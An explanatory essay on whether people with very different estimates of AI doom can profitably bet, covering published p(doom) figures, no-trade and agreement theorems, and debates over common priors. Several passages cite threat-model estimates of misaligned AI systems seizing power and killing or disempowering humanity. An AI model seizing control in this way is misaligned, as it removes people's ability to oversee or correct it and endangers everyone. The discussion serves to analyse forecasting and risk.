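# Can people who disagree about AI doom trade on their disagreement?

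## The dispute over AI doom and what a trade needs

"AI doom" is an informal name for a catastrophe in which artificial intelligence kills humanity or permanently takes control of its future. Researchers, executives and forecasters disagree widely about its probability, which they call p(doom). Some think doom is the likely result of building machines much smarter than people, while others think the chance is too small to worry about.

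When two people disagree that much about an election, they can usually find a bet that both want to take. This is harder with doom, because if the world ends, the winner can't collect the money or spend it. But money can change hands before then, and people can also trade shares, loans and bets on earlier events. The question is which trades, if any, both sides would accept.

### How far apart the probabilities are

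Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and former chief AI scientist at Meta, is at the low end. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), lists his figure as below 0.01%. He considers any such number a wild guess, but has called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is at the other end of the range. Growiec and Prettner list his estimate as above 95%. He told a New York Times reporter 99.5% when they first met, according to the reporter's profile in DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, but he now tells people to "stop making up these numbers". The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate is 99.99%. If we take these estimates at face value and assume a dollar could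 still buy things after doom, a promise to pay one dollar if doom occurred would be worth more than 95 cents to Yudkowsky and less than a hundredth of a cent to LeCun.

Many people's estimates fall between them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has said 10–20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. This middle range became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team working on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, replied in agreement. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and put the chance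 at more than 10% within the next decade. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considers the current risks low.

Hubinger's statement is easier to bet on than most because it specifies an event and a deadline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is too vague to settle a bet without a dispute. Even a clear deadline can be misreported. Within about a week, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, had changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030".

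Shendruk's main complaint is that nobody has measured anything, so a p(doom) is only "a hunch with a percent sign". Hinton has similarly called such estimates wild guesses. People often bet on hunches, though, and a bet requires only that each side will act on its number. The more serious worry is that some people would not act on the number they state. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who would find anything from 5% to 50% reasonable may buy the one-dollar promise only below 5 cents, sell it only above 50 cents, and do nothing at prices in between.

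### Which catastrophes count

Part of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Growiec and Prettner count both extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom. In the second case, people are alive, but machines make every decision that matters and nobody can take the power back. Even one person's figure can vary widely with the definition. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out the estimates of Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. Christiano gave a 22% chance to an AI takeover and 11% to a takeover in which most humans die. He gave another 9% to most humans dying for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war. He put the chance that humanity somehow irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. Christiano's p(doom) is therefore 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending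 on which of these outcomes count as doom.

Ryan Greenblatt draws a similar distinction in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, about half of the people then alive die in expectation, and literal extinction is only about 25% likely. Keeping humans alive would take a tiny share of such systems' resources, so even a faint preference for it could be enough. Greenblatt calls the notes speculative and low-effort, and one commenter who shared many of the intuitions thought even faint concern for humans unlikely. Someone who gives takeover a 40% chance and accepts Greenblatt's guess would give extinction a 10% chance. So if one person says 40%, meaning takeover, and another says 10%, meaning extinction, they may have no disagreement to trade on.

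For a trade, the useful definition of doom is an AI-caused catastrophe after which nobody can collect or use money. This can happen without extinction. Greenblatt describes an AI that boils the oceans but keeps some humans alive in a shelter, where there would presumably be no working banks. Lesser catastrophes are a separate matter. If people bet on whether AI will cause a thousand deaths, for example, most of them will survive to settle the bet. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that has AI forecasters estimate the chance of such AI-caused disasters, ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population.

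The pessimist in a trade is the person who gives doom the higher probability, and the optimist is the person who gives it the lower one. Hubinger, at a little over 10%, would therefore be the pessimist in a trade with LeCun and the optimist in a trade with Yudkowsky.

### How an ordinary bet works

Suppose two residents of a city disagree about whether a new bridge will open by the end of the month. One gives it a 40% chance, the other 5%. The first pays the second 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the bridge opens in time and nothing if it does not. If the bridge opens in time, the buyer gains 80 cents and the seller loses 80 cents. If it does not, the seller keeps the 20 cents.

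Each side can work out an expected gain by multiplying what it wins or loses in each case by the probability of that case, and adding up:

- Buyer: 0.40 × $0.80 − 0.60 × $0.20 = $0.20
- Seller: 0.95 × $0.20 − 0.05 × $0.80 = $0.15

So both expect to profit, and their expected profits add up to 35 cents. But the bet is zero-sum in money, because whatever one side wins, the other loses. The total is 35 cents only because each side calculates its expected profit with a different probability. An onlooker who applied a single probability q to both sides would get expected profits of q − 0.20 for the buyer and 0.20 − q for the seller, which add up to zero. The onlooker can therefore tell that the two residents cannot both be right to expect a profit, without knowing which of them is wrong.

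Both expect to gain at any price between 5 and 40 cents. Their expected gains always add up to 35 cents, the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the dollar at stake, so the price only affects how they split this imagined gain.

### What the simple sum leaves out

People value money for what it does for them, so economists work with expected utility, which is the benefit a person would get in each outcome, weighted by how probable that person thinks the outcome is. Marginal utility is the benefit of one more dollar. It usually falls as people get richer, and it can also depend on the event itself. If the buyer owns a shop that will struggle without the bridge, a dollar may be worth twice as much to the buyer when the bridge stays shut. The highest price the buyer would pay then drops from 40 cents to 25, because 0.40 × 75 cents equals 0.60 × 25 cents × 2. The buyer still believes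 the probability is 40%, so anyone who inferred that belief from the price would get it wrong.

Beliefs can also shift while the two sides are haggling. If the buyer learns that the seller is an engineer on the bridge, the buyer may no longer think 40% is reasonable. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they hold before receiving any private information, and their posterior is the set they hold after taking that information into account. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. When two people shake hands on a bet, it becomes common knowledge between them that both are willing to make it.

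Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. In Growiec and Prettner's model of an economy under AI control, consumption at time t is weighted by both e^(−ρt), where ρ measures plain impatience, and M(t), the probability that humanity has survived until then. With a constant yearly extinction risk m, the two weights combine into e^(−(ρ+m)t), so extinction risk has the same effect as extra impatience. With ρ at 2% and no extinction risk, a benefit ten years away keeps 82% of its weight. A yearly extinction risk of 3% cuts that to 61%.

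The real interest rate is the rate at which savings grow after inflation, and it can make a bet unattractive even when the two sides disagree widely. Suppose the bridge contract takes ten years to settle. An exchange holds both stakes, 20 cents from the buyer and 80 from the seller, in a form that only keeps pace with inflation, while ordinary savings earn 3% a year above inflation. The seller's 80 cents would grow to about $1.08 in savings, whereas the bet returns a dollar with 95% probability, an expected 95 cents, so the seller refuses. The buyer would still accept, and a higher price might bring the seller back. But both expect to do better than saving only at prices from about 29.3 to 29.8 cents, compared with 5 to 40 cents if savings earned no real interest.

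### Four conditions for a trade on doom

A trade on doom has to meet four conditions at once, and the bridge contract shows where each of them bites.

*The difference in belief must survive learning that the other side wants to bet.* When a pessimist meets a well-informed and eager optimist, both learn something. If each then moves towards the other's view, the gap that made the bet attractive may close before they sign. The correction can be large. Hinton's personal impression has been that the risk is above 50%, and he arrives at 10–20% only after giving weight to the people who disagree.

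*The payoff is worth something to the winner.* If the bet is on doom instead of the bridge, the buyer pays 20 cents for a dollar that arrives when dollars are useless. The buyer can no longer count the 80-cent prize, which leaves a 60% chance of losing 20 cents, an expected loss of 12 cents. A firmer belief in doom can't turn that into a gain. The psychologist Philip Tetlock taught forecasters to tie a prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait, but Harford calls this method "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone dies. One way around this is for the optimist to pay at the start, as the economist Bryan Caplan has done.

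*The loser will pay.* The bridge exchange holds both stakes, so neither side has to trust the other. If a pessimist instead takes money now and promises to return it with interest in ten or twenty years, the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay. By then the pessimist may be broke or dead of ordinary causes, and someone who sincerely expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. The optimist could demand that the pessimist lock the money away as security, but then the pessimist couldn't enjoy it before the end, which was the point of taking it.

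*The terms are better than what each side could get elsewhere.* The optimist can put the same money into shares or bonds. The pessimist can borrow from a bank or trade in the stock market, as the economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who expect doom to do. An optimist whose savings earn 3% will not lend to a pessimist at 2%, and a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 5% has no reason to pay an optimist 8%.

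## Why private information alone does not produce a bet

If one person has seen a test result and another hasn't, their probabilities will differ, but this difference leaves no room for a price when both start from the same prior and each thinks through what the other's behaviour reveals. No-trade theorems establish this result, so the bridge example does not extend to every difference in probabilities. The theorems matter for doom because staff at AI laboratories have evidence that outsiders lack, and under these conditions that evidence alone could not support a bet.

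### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved the result that the others build on. If two people have the same prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have quite different evidence.

Aumann's own example can be retold with cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the event in question is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what kind of information the other gets. Ann's information sorts the four possible states into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's sorts them into {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Each sorting is called an information partition, and its groups are called cells. A person can tell which cell the true state is in, but can't tell the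 states within a cell apart.

Suppose the card is the 1. Ann gives the event a probability of 1/2, because one of the two cards in her cell fits. Bob gives it 1/3. Bob knows Ann's probability because she would give 1/2 whatever the card, and Ann knows Bob's because she knows the card isn't the 4. So they have the same prior, know each other's posteriors, and still disagree.

This is possible because Bob's probability is not common knowledge. Bob can't rule out that the card is a 3. If it were, Ann would know only that it was a 3 or a 4, and would think that Bob might be certain of the event. So Bob can't be sure that Ann knows his probability.

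The same chain of reasoning gives an exact definition of common knowledge. The chain starts with the true state and adds every state that Ann or Bob considers possible. It then adds every state that either of them would consider possible in any of those, and repeats this step until there are no new states to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state in the chain. In the card game, the chain includes all four cards, and Bob's probability is 1/3 for three of them but 1 for the last.

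The proof is short:

1. Let P be the set of states that the chain reaches. P consists of whole cells of Ann's, and equally of whole cells of Bob's, because the chain takes in all of any cell it touches.
2. If Ann's posterior q₁ is common knowledge, she has that same posterior in each of her cells inside P. The event therefore takes up a fraction q₁ of the prior probability of each cell.
3. Adding up her cells, the event takes up a fraction q₁ of P as a whole.
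4. The same sum over Bob's cells gives a fraction q₂ of P.
5. Both fractions describe the same event within the same P, measured with the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

The common prior matters only in step 5. If Ann and Bob had started with different probabilities for the four cards, they could have measured P differently, and their numbers would not have had to match.

### Announcing probabilities in turn

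Ann and Bob can reach common knowledge by talking. Ann says 1/2, and Bob learns nothing from this. Bob says 1/3, which rules out the 4. If the card were the 3, Ann would now know it and would drop to zero. Instead she says 1/2 again, so Bob concludes that the card is a 1 or a 2 and moves to 1/2 himself.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied this process in general in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). Such an exchange, which they call a Bayesian dialogue in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), always ends in agreement. But for any number of rounds n, they could construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting numbers n − 1 times and agree only in the last round.

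The probability they agree on may not reflect most of what they know. Suppose Ann sees the result of one fair coin toss, Bob sees the result of another, and each estimates the probability that the two match. Each says 1/2 whatever they see, so they agree at once, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Such cases are rare because different evidence usually leads to different probabilities, and stating the probability then reveals the evidence.

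People can also state the same probability on the basis of very different amounts of evidence. Aumann imagines two people who know nothing about a coin's bias and see different tosses of it. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should give heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss, and so should someone who has seen three heads and one tail. If Ann says 2/3 and Bob says 1/3, neither can tell how far to revise their estimate without knowing how many tosses the other saw. They have to keep exchanging revised numbers, and the theorem implies they can stop only when the numbers are equal. People who announce a p(doom) are in a similar position, since an estimate of 10% can come from years of experiments or from a hunch.

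### When an offer is evidence against accepting it

People negotiating a bet reveal some of their private information by saying yes or no, even if they never state their probabilities. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) proved in *Don't Bet on It* that if two people share a prior and it is common knowledge what kind of information each has, discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

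*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) illustrates this with an example. Ann and Bob agree that an event has a 50% chance. One of five reports then arrives, but neither can tell exactly which one. The table gives the prior probability of each combination of report and outcome, and what Ann and Bob can each tell about the report.

| Report | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Ann sees | Bob sees |
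|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Under the proposed bet, Bob pays Ann a dollar if the event happens, and Ann pays Bob a dollar if it doesn't. Suppose report 3 arrives. Ann learns only that it is report 3 or 4, and gives the event a two-thirds chance. Bob learns only that it is report 2 or 3, and gives the event a one-third chance. If each considers only their own evidence, both accept the bet.

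If Ann had seen "1 or 2", her own evidence would give her a 56% chance of winning, which slightly favours the bet. But Bob would refuse after report 1, because he would know that the event had an 80% chance. If he accepts, the report must be 2, and Ann's chance of winning is only 25%, so she should refuse. Likewise, Bob should refuse when he sees "4 or 5", because Ann would refuse after report 5. Her acceptance would mean that the report was 4, which makes the bet a bad one for him.

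That leaves the case where Ann sees "3 or 4". She now knows that Bob accepts only if the report is 3, in which case the event has a 50% chance of happening. The bet then has an expected value of zero for both of them, so they both refuse if they are even slightly averse to risk. Because the bet takes effect only if both accept, each has to value it assuming the other accepts, and that assumption removes the advantage each thought they had.

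Milgrom and Stokey's theorem extends this to any number of traders and any form of market. It has four conditions:

- The traders are risk-averse, or at least don't enjoy risk for its own sake.
- The starting allocation is efficient. Before the private information arrives, no trade that depends on the event could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.
- Beliefs are concordant, which means that everyone agrees how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and how likely if it weren't.
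- At the moment of trading, it is common knowledge that the two sides of the trade balance and that everyone finds it at least as good as not trading.

Under these conditions every trader is indifferent between the trade and no trade, and if all are strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place. The proof relies on contracts the traders could have signed before the news arrived. If all of them would accept some trade in a certain situation, they could have agreed in advance to make it whenever that situation arose. That contract would have improved on the starting allocation, which was assumed to be efficient already. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him as a member.

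The theorem requires concordant beliefs. A common prior guarantees them, but two people with different priors about the event can also have them if they agree on how to read the evidence. Those two would have bet on their different priors before the evidence came in, and the evidence gives them no reason to bet again. Most people who disagree about doom have never had the chance to make that earlier bet, so the theorem's efficiency condition is the one to doubt.

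The economist Jean Tirole extended the argument to whole markets in 1982. In a purely speculative market, gains and losses always add up to zero. Rational traders take part only if they expect not to lose, given what they know and the price they see. With a common prior, those expected gains must average zero, so nobody can expect a profit. Tirole showed that this holds for a finite group of traders even if they hope to resell at a higher price.

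### A laboratory insider and an outside sceptic

Suppose an insider at an AI laboratory and a sceptic outside it both start by giving doom a 10% chance. Suppose also, for now, that a contract paying $1 in case of doom pays money the winner could actually use. The laboratory tests its newest model and only the insider sees the result. Both agree that a bad result has a 90% chance if doom is on the way and a 10% chance if it isn't. After a bad result, the insider's probability of doom is

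(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%.

After a good result it would be about 1.2%.

The result is bad, and the insider offers 30 cents for the contract. At the sceptic's current estimate of 10%, selling would bring an expected gain of 20 cents. But an insider who had seen a good result would value the contract at about a cent and would never have offered 30, so the sceptic can infer that the result was bad. The sceptic's estimate rises to 50%, at which selling for 30 cents means an expected loss of 20 cents, and the sceptic turns the offer down. The sceptic now wants at least 50 cents and the insider won't pay more than that, so there is no price at which both expect to gain, and they don't trade.

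The sceptic may also have private evidence, perhaps from watching earlier predictions about AI fail. The sceptic's willingness to sell would then lower the insider's estimate, and they would again have nothing to bet on.

People publish their p(doom), and the numbers stay far apart. Hinton did give weight to other people's views, but nobody would expect Yudkowsky and LeCun to converge after one more exchange of figures. If they shared a prior and trusted each other's honesty and reasoning, they should converge. So private information can't be all that separates them. Aumann noticed that, in general, people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily" about probabilities. This could count as evidence against common priors, but Aumann didn't think it conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors.

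### What lets trade back in

People trade heavily in real financial markets, so at least one of the conditions must often fail. The simplest exception is a need to hedge. A farmer and a miller can both gain from fixing next year's grain price even if they agree about what it is likely to be. But a hedge provides money when it is needed most, and money is useless after doom, so nobody needs a payment that arrives only then. Hedging matters more for lesser catastrophes and ordinary investments. An AI lab employee whose savings are all in the company's shares has good reason to sell some, and a buyer who knows this needn't take the sale as bad news about the company.

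Some traders, whom economists call noise traders, also act on signals that have nothing to do with value, such as a commentator's advice. Magnani and Oprea (2026) explain in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade* that their presence makes others more willing to trade, because the person on the other side may not know anything special. An informed pessimist can hide among them in the stock market, but not in a private bet between two named people. Even so, offering a private bet reveals less about what someone knows if they bet mainly to make a public point.

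Common knowledge can also fail. In the table, Ann may check only that Bob, relying on his own evidence, would accept after either report 3 or report 4. She concludes that she learns nothing from his acceptance, Bob reasons the same way, and they bet. Each knows the other is willing, but their willingness isn't common knowledge.

Small failures of common knowledge leave only small disagreements. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit, 2025) describes a theorem by Monderer, Samet and Neeman that if people share a prior and are close to having common knowledge of their posteriors, those posteriors must be close together. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves a similar limit that also covers noisy communication. A little uncertainty about what the other side thinks could explain a gap of a few percentage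 points, but not one between 0.01% and 95%.

Bounded reasoning is a more serious candidate, since many people never ask why someone wants to bet with them. In Magnani and Oprea's experiment, each member of a pair owned an object of unknown value and received a noisy clue about it. They could swap objects for a small fee if both agreed. Someone reasoning correctly would never swap, because an owner who wants to swap probably has bad news about their own object, yet 66% of participants chose to swap. The experimenters also had people decide separately for each combination of the two clues, so they didn't have to infer anything from the other's willingness to swap. Only 10–20% chose to swap in cases where giving too much weight to their own clue couldn't explain the choice either. Trade was more common among the participants who scored best on cognitive tests.

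Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008), in *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, found that participants in an experimental market approached the no-trade result through experience rather than by reasoning. People can't get that experience with bets on doom, because doom can happen only once. A sceptic might well take the insider's 30 cents without wondering why it was offered, but this would be an oversight, and the sceptic would want to withdraw once someone explained the argument.

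People with different priors can still want to bet after each learns why the other does. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) gives an example with the same structure as the two coins. Suppose Ann believes that the coins match with probability 1/3, while Bob believes that they match with probability 2/3. Neither changes their probability after seeing their own coin, and announcing their probabilities repeatedly doesn't change them either. If Bob pays Ann 50 cents and she agrees to pay him a dollar if the coins match, both expect to gain about 17 cents, and each knows that the other does too.

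Galanis also asks when private information blocks trade even between people with different priors. In the clearest case, one trader is known to always know what the contract is worth, so nobody else should want to trade with that person. An oil expert who would know for certain if a well were dry can also stop trade in it, even if the expert couldn't put a value on a productive well. The expert's valuation would be lowest if the well were dry and higher otherwise, so it can't be common knowledge while a dry well remains possible.

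Catastrophe bonds pay high interest, but investors lose their principal if, say, a hurricane strikes. In Galanis's account, investors are willing to buy them because everyone knows that no scientist can predict the hurricane with certainty. The bonds usually run for one to five years, and Galanis suspects that scientists could predict too much over longer periods. Doom is currently like the hurricane, because no laboratory has a test that would settle whether it will happen. An insider who says "10%" also shows that they don't know the answer, which removes this particular obstacle to a bet. The obstacle would return if people came to believe that a laboratory might have decisive evidence.

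People with a common prior may still bet if they draw different conclusions from the same public report. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives an example in which two traders start with the same beliefs, and each has 5 units of a good in each of three possible states. After the report, both prefer a deal that gives one of them 5.30 units in the second state and 4.81 in the other two, and gives the other trader the rest. A laboratory's safety report could have the same effect if a pessimist and an optimist interpret it by different rules.

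Private information still discourages betting when priors differ. Stephen Morris shows in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* that if both sides also have private information that varies smoothly, each will bet for the event at good enough odds and against it at good enough odds, but will refuse any odds in between. An optimist who puts the chance of doom at 1% might sell the one-dollar contract for 5 cents to a pessimist who reads the same newspapers, but want far more from someone who works at Anthropic. The two sides will bet on doom only if their priors differ by enough to outweigh what each fears the other knows.

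## When different starting beliefs make a bet acceptable

How far apart the priors must be depends on how much each side might know. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, Morris considers two people betting on an election. Each gets a private clue, a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher if the Republican is going to win. They bet only if one person's prior odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen) are more than four times the other's. With clues of this kind about doom, an optimist who started at 1% could bet with a pessimist who started at 4%, but not with one who started at 3%.

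Even with a wider gap in starting beliefs, two people may seldom agree to bet. Suppose one starts at 75%, the other at 25%, and they consider an even-money bet. If they looked only at their own clues, they would bet 53% of the time. Once each considers what the other's acceptance implies, they bet only 19% of the time.

That leaves open whether different priors always make some bet possible, and whether a reasonable person would keep their prior after learning that someone else has a different one. Suppose again, for now, that the winner of a bet on doom can collect.

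### Either a common prior or a bet

An agreeable bet is a zero-sum bet in which it is common knowledge that every party expects to gain. The no-trade theorems imply that no such bet exists among people with a common prior. If the number of possible states is finite, an agreeable bet always exists among people whose beliefs could not have come from a common prior.

Morris proved this in a doctoral thesis and published it in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (1994). In *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020), Morris admits to having "foolishly" attached little importance to the result. Yossi Feinberg, a student of Aumann's, later found it independently. Samet's proof in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (1998) is the easiest to picture.

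In the example of the outside sceptic and the laboratory insider, only the insider sees the test result. We can simplify it by assuming that doom never follows a good result, which leaves three possible states: a good result without doom, a bad result without doom, and a bad result with doom. The insider puts the probability of doom after a bad result at 50%. The sceptic, who thinks bad results usually mean little, puts it at only 10%.

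| | Bad result, doom | Bad result, no doom | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's probabilities | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Insider's, after a bad result | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Insider's, after a good result | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Insider's gain from the bet | +$10 | −$6 | +$0.50 |

We can plot these beliefs in a triangle with one state at each corner. Each point represents a set of probabilities, and the closer the point is to a corner, the more likely that corner's state is. The sceptic has no private information, so the sceptic's beliefs are a single point. The insider could have started with any probability of a bad result, as long as doom accounted for half of it. The insider's possible priors therefore form a straight line from the good-result corner to the middle of the opposite side.

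If the sceptic's probabilities were 10%, 10% and 80%, the sceptic's point would be on the insider's line and would be a common prior. At 2%, 18% and 80% it is off the line, so no single prior could have led to both sets of beliefs. We can then draw another straight line between the sceptic's point and the insider's line. Any such line describes a bet, because the break-even probabilities for any fixed set of payments form a straight line. The insider expects to gain on one side of it and the sceptic on the other.

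The break-even line for the payments in the table runs through the gap. After a bad result, the insider expects to gain 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $6 = $2, and after a good result, they get 50 cents for certain. The sceptic expects to gain 0.18 × $6 − 0.02 × $10 − 0.80 × $0.50 = $0.48.

No payments would have made the bet acceptable to both sides if the sceptic's beliefs had been on the insider's line. If the sceptic's probabilities had been 10%, 10% and 80%, then whatever the payments, the sceptic's expected loss would have equalled 20% of the insider's expected gain after a bad result plus 80% of the insider's gain after a good one. So if the insider expected to gain in both cases, the sceptic would have to expect a loss.

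With more states, the triangle becomes a shape with more dimensions, and the dividing line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A person's possible priors form a convex set because any mixture of two of them is also a possible prior. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a hyperplane fits between any two such sets that don't touch.

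The insider and the sceptic don't need to mention the test in their contract. If the insider again offers 30 cents for the one-dollar contract after a bad result, this sceptic raises their probability estimate only from 2% to 10%, and still expects to gain 20 cents by selling. The earlier sceptic refused because they agreed with the insider about what a bad result meant.

Samet's proof covers any number of people, and it implies that three people can sometimes find a bet when no two of them can. Suppose the possible states are A, B and C. Ann can tell only whether the state is C, Bob only whether it is A, and Carol only whether it is B. When they can't tell, Ann thinks A is twice as likely as B, Bob thinks B is twice as likely as C, and Carol thinks C is twice as likely as A. Any two of them could have started from the same prior. All three could not, because A would have to be eight times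 as likely as itself. The following bet works for all three:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +$3 | −$5 | +$2 |
| Bob | +$2 | +$3 | −$5 |
| Carol | −$5 | +$2 | +$3 |

In every state, each of them either receives $2 for certain or expects to gain about 33 cents. People using an exchange with many participants may therefore find bets that they would not find by approaching others one at a time.

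*Belief consistency and trade consistency* (Lehrer and Samet, 2014) shows that whenever an agreeable bet exists, an outsider can also make a certain profit from the people who disagree. A bookmaker could offer the insider and the sceptic the payments in the first table, minus half of what each expects to gain. Both would still expect a profit, and the bookmaker would collect $1.24 after a bad result and 49 cents after a good one, whether or not doom followed.

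Feinberg extended the theorem to some infinite sets of states in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors* (2000), but also found a case in which people have neither a common prior nor an agreeable bet. A more practical limit is that the theorem lets payments depend on anything, including what each person privately knew. Morris shows that if people can bet on an event but not on what others know about it, some differences in priors leave them without an agreeable bet.

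Neither limit affects two people who have no private information. If a pessimist gives doom a 40% chance, an optimist gives it 2%, and each keeps their own estimate despite knowing the other's, they can trade the one-dollar contract at any price between 2 and 40 cents.

### Can reasonable people start from different priors?

Suppose this pessimist and this optimist have read the same books and papers about AI. The bet depends on each of them sticking to their own estimate after hearing the other's, and economists have argued for decades about whether rational people would do that.

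As Aumann summarizes a 1968 argument by the game theorist John Harsanyi, people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for giving different probabilities, so any difference between them must come from different information. Having the same information in this sense requires much more than having read the same papers. One reader may have spent twenty years watching software projects fail, while another may have seen machines overtake people at one task after another. Neither could list everything from those years that affects how they read a paper. If Harsanyi is right, each should treat the other's probability as a summary of the other's experience, and they should end up agreeing.

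If the optimist and the pessimist disagree, at least one of them is making a mistake. Aumann reports a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may ignore information they find unpleasant. The pessimist will probably think the optimist is doing this.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own tastes but not their own probabilities. The standard theory of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, derives each person's tastes and probabilities from that person's own choices. None of its axioms requires two people's probabilities to match. By that standard, both readers can be rational even though they started with different probabilities, because each is consistent and would respond correctly to new evidence.

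*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) quotes a 1987 passage in which Aumann distinguishes tastes from probabilities. He argues that it makes no sense to ask an expert what one's own tastes should be, but "one may well ask for expert advice on probabilities". Such advice is useful when two people disagree about whether a bridge will open on time. It helps less with AI doom, because they could consult Yudkowsky and LeCun, who disagree with each other, and remain as far apart as they started.

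Faruk Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) raises a different problem: it isn't clear what a common prior is. It may be only a mathematical device for describing what people now believe about one another's beliefs. In that case, it is meaningless to say that everyone agreed at an earlier stage. If people did pass through such a stage, Gul argues, the theory is no longer Bayesian. The two readers never had a moment when they knew nothing about the world but had a probability for doom.

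Aumann replied the same year. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) summarizes his reply as saying that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, so common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior. This mostly restates Harsanyi's position rather than defending it. Feinberg's version of the converse theorem answers Gul better, because it defines a common prior entirely by what people know and believe now. By that definition, the two readers lack a common prior if each knows the other's number and they still want to bet. This gives the idea of a common prior a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that lacking one is irrational.

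### Where the priors came from

Hanson instead asks what people must believe about how they got their priors. Someone who is certain that fleas sing ought to drop the belief after learning that an experimenter adjusted their brain to make them certain. Hanson thinks that many ordinary differences in priors have the same defect.

To make this precise, Hanson gives each person a pre-prior, a set of probabilities that covers both what the world is like and which priors people end up with. People are pre-rational if learning who got which prior would take them from their pre-prior to exactly the prior they have. In symbols,

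q<sub>i</sub>(E | p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>N</sub>) = p<sub>i</sub>(E),

where q<sub>i</sub> is person i's pre-prior, p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub> are the priors of all N people, and E is any event. Only i's own prior appears on the right. So once i knows that prior, nobody else's prior can tell i anything more about E.

Suppose the two readers attribute their difference to temperament. One is gloomy and the other cheerful, and both accept that chance could as easily have given them each other's temperament, whether or not doom is coming. The pessimist must then give doom the same probability regardless of who got which temperament. But pre-rationality requires that probability to be 40% if the pessimist got the gloomy temperament and 2% if the pessimist got the cheerful one. These requirements conflict, so the pessimist has to give up either the 40% or the temperament explanation.

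Justifying the 40% estimate requires strange assumptions. A probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, and 2% is odds of 1 to 49, so the odds differ by a factor of about 33. The pessimist would have to believe that the odds of getting the gloomy temperament instead of the cheerful one are 33 times higher if doom is coming than if it isn't. The optimist would have to believe that their own cheerfulness is equally strong evidence that doom isn't coming. Each would also have to believe that, once they know their own temperament, they can learn nothing more about whether doom is coming from the other's.

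Genes don't work like this, since siblings inherit theirs through the same random process. Hanson sees little evidence that upbringing does either. Some children might be better at picking up useful information from the adults around them, but that would give them different information rather than different priors.

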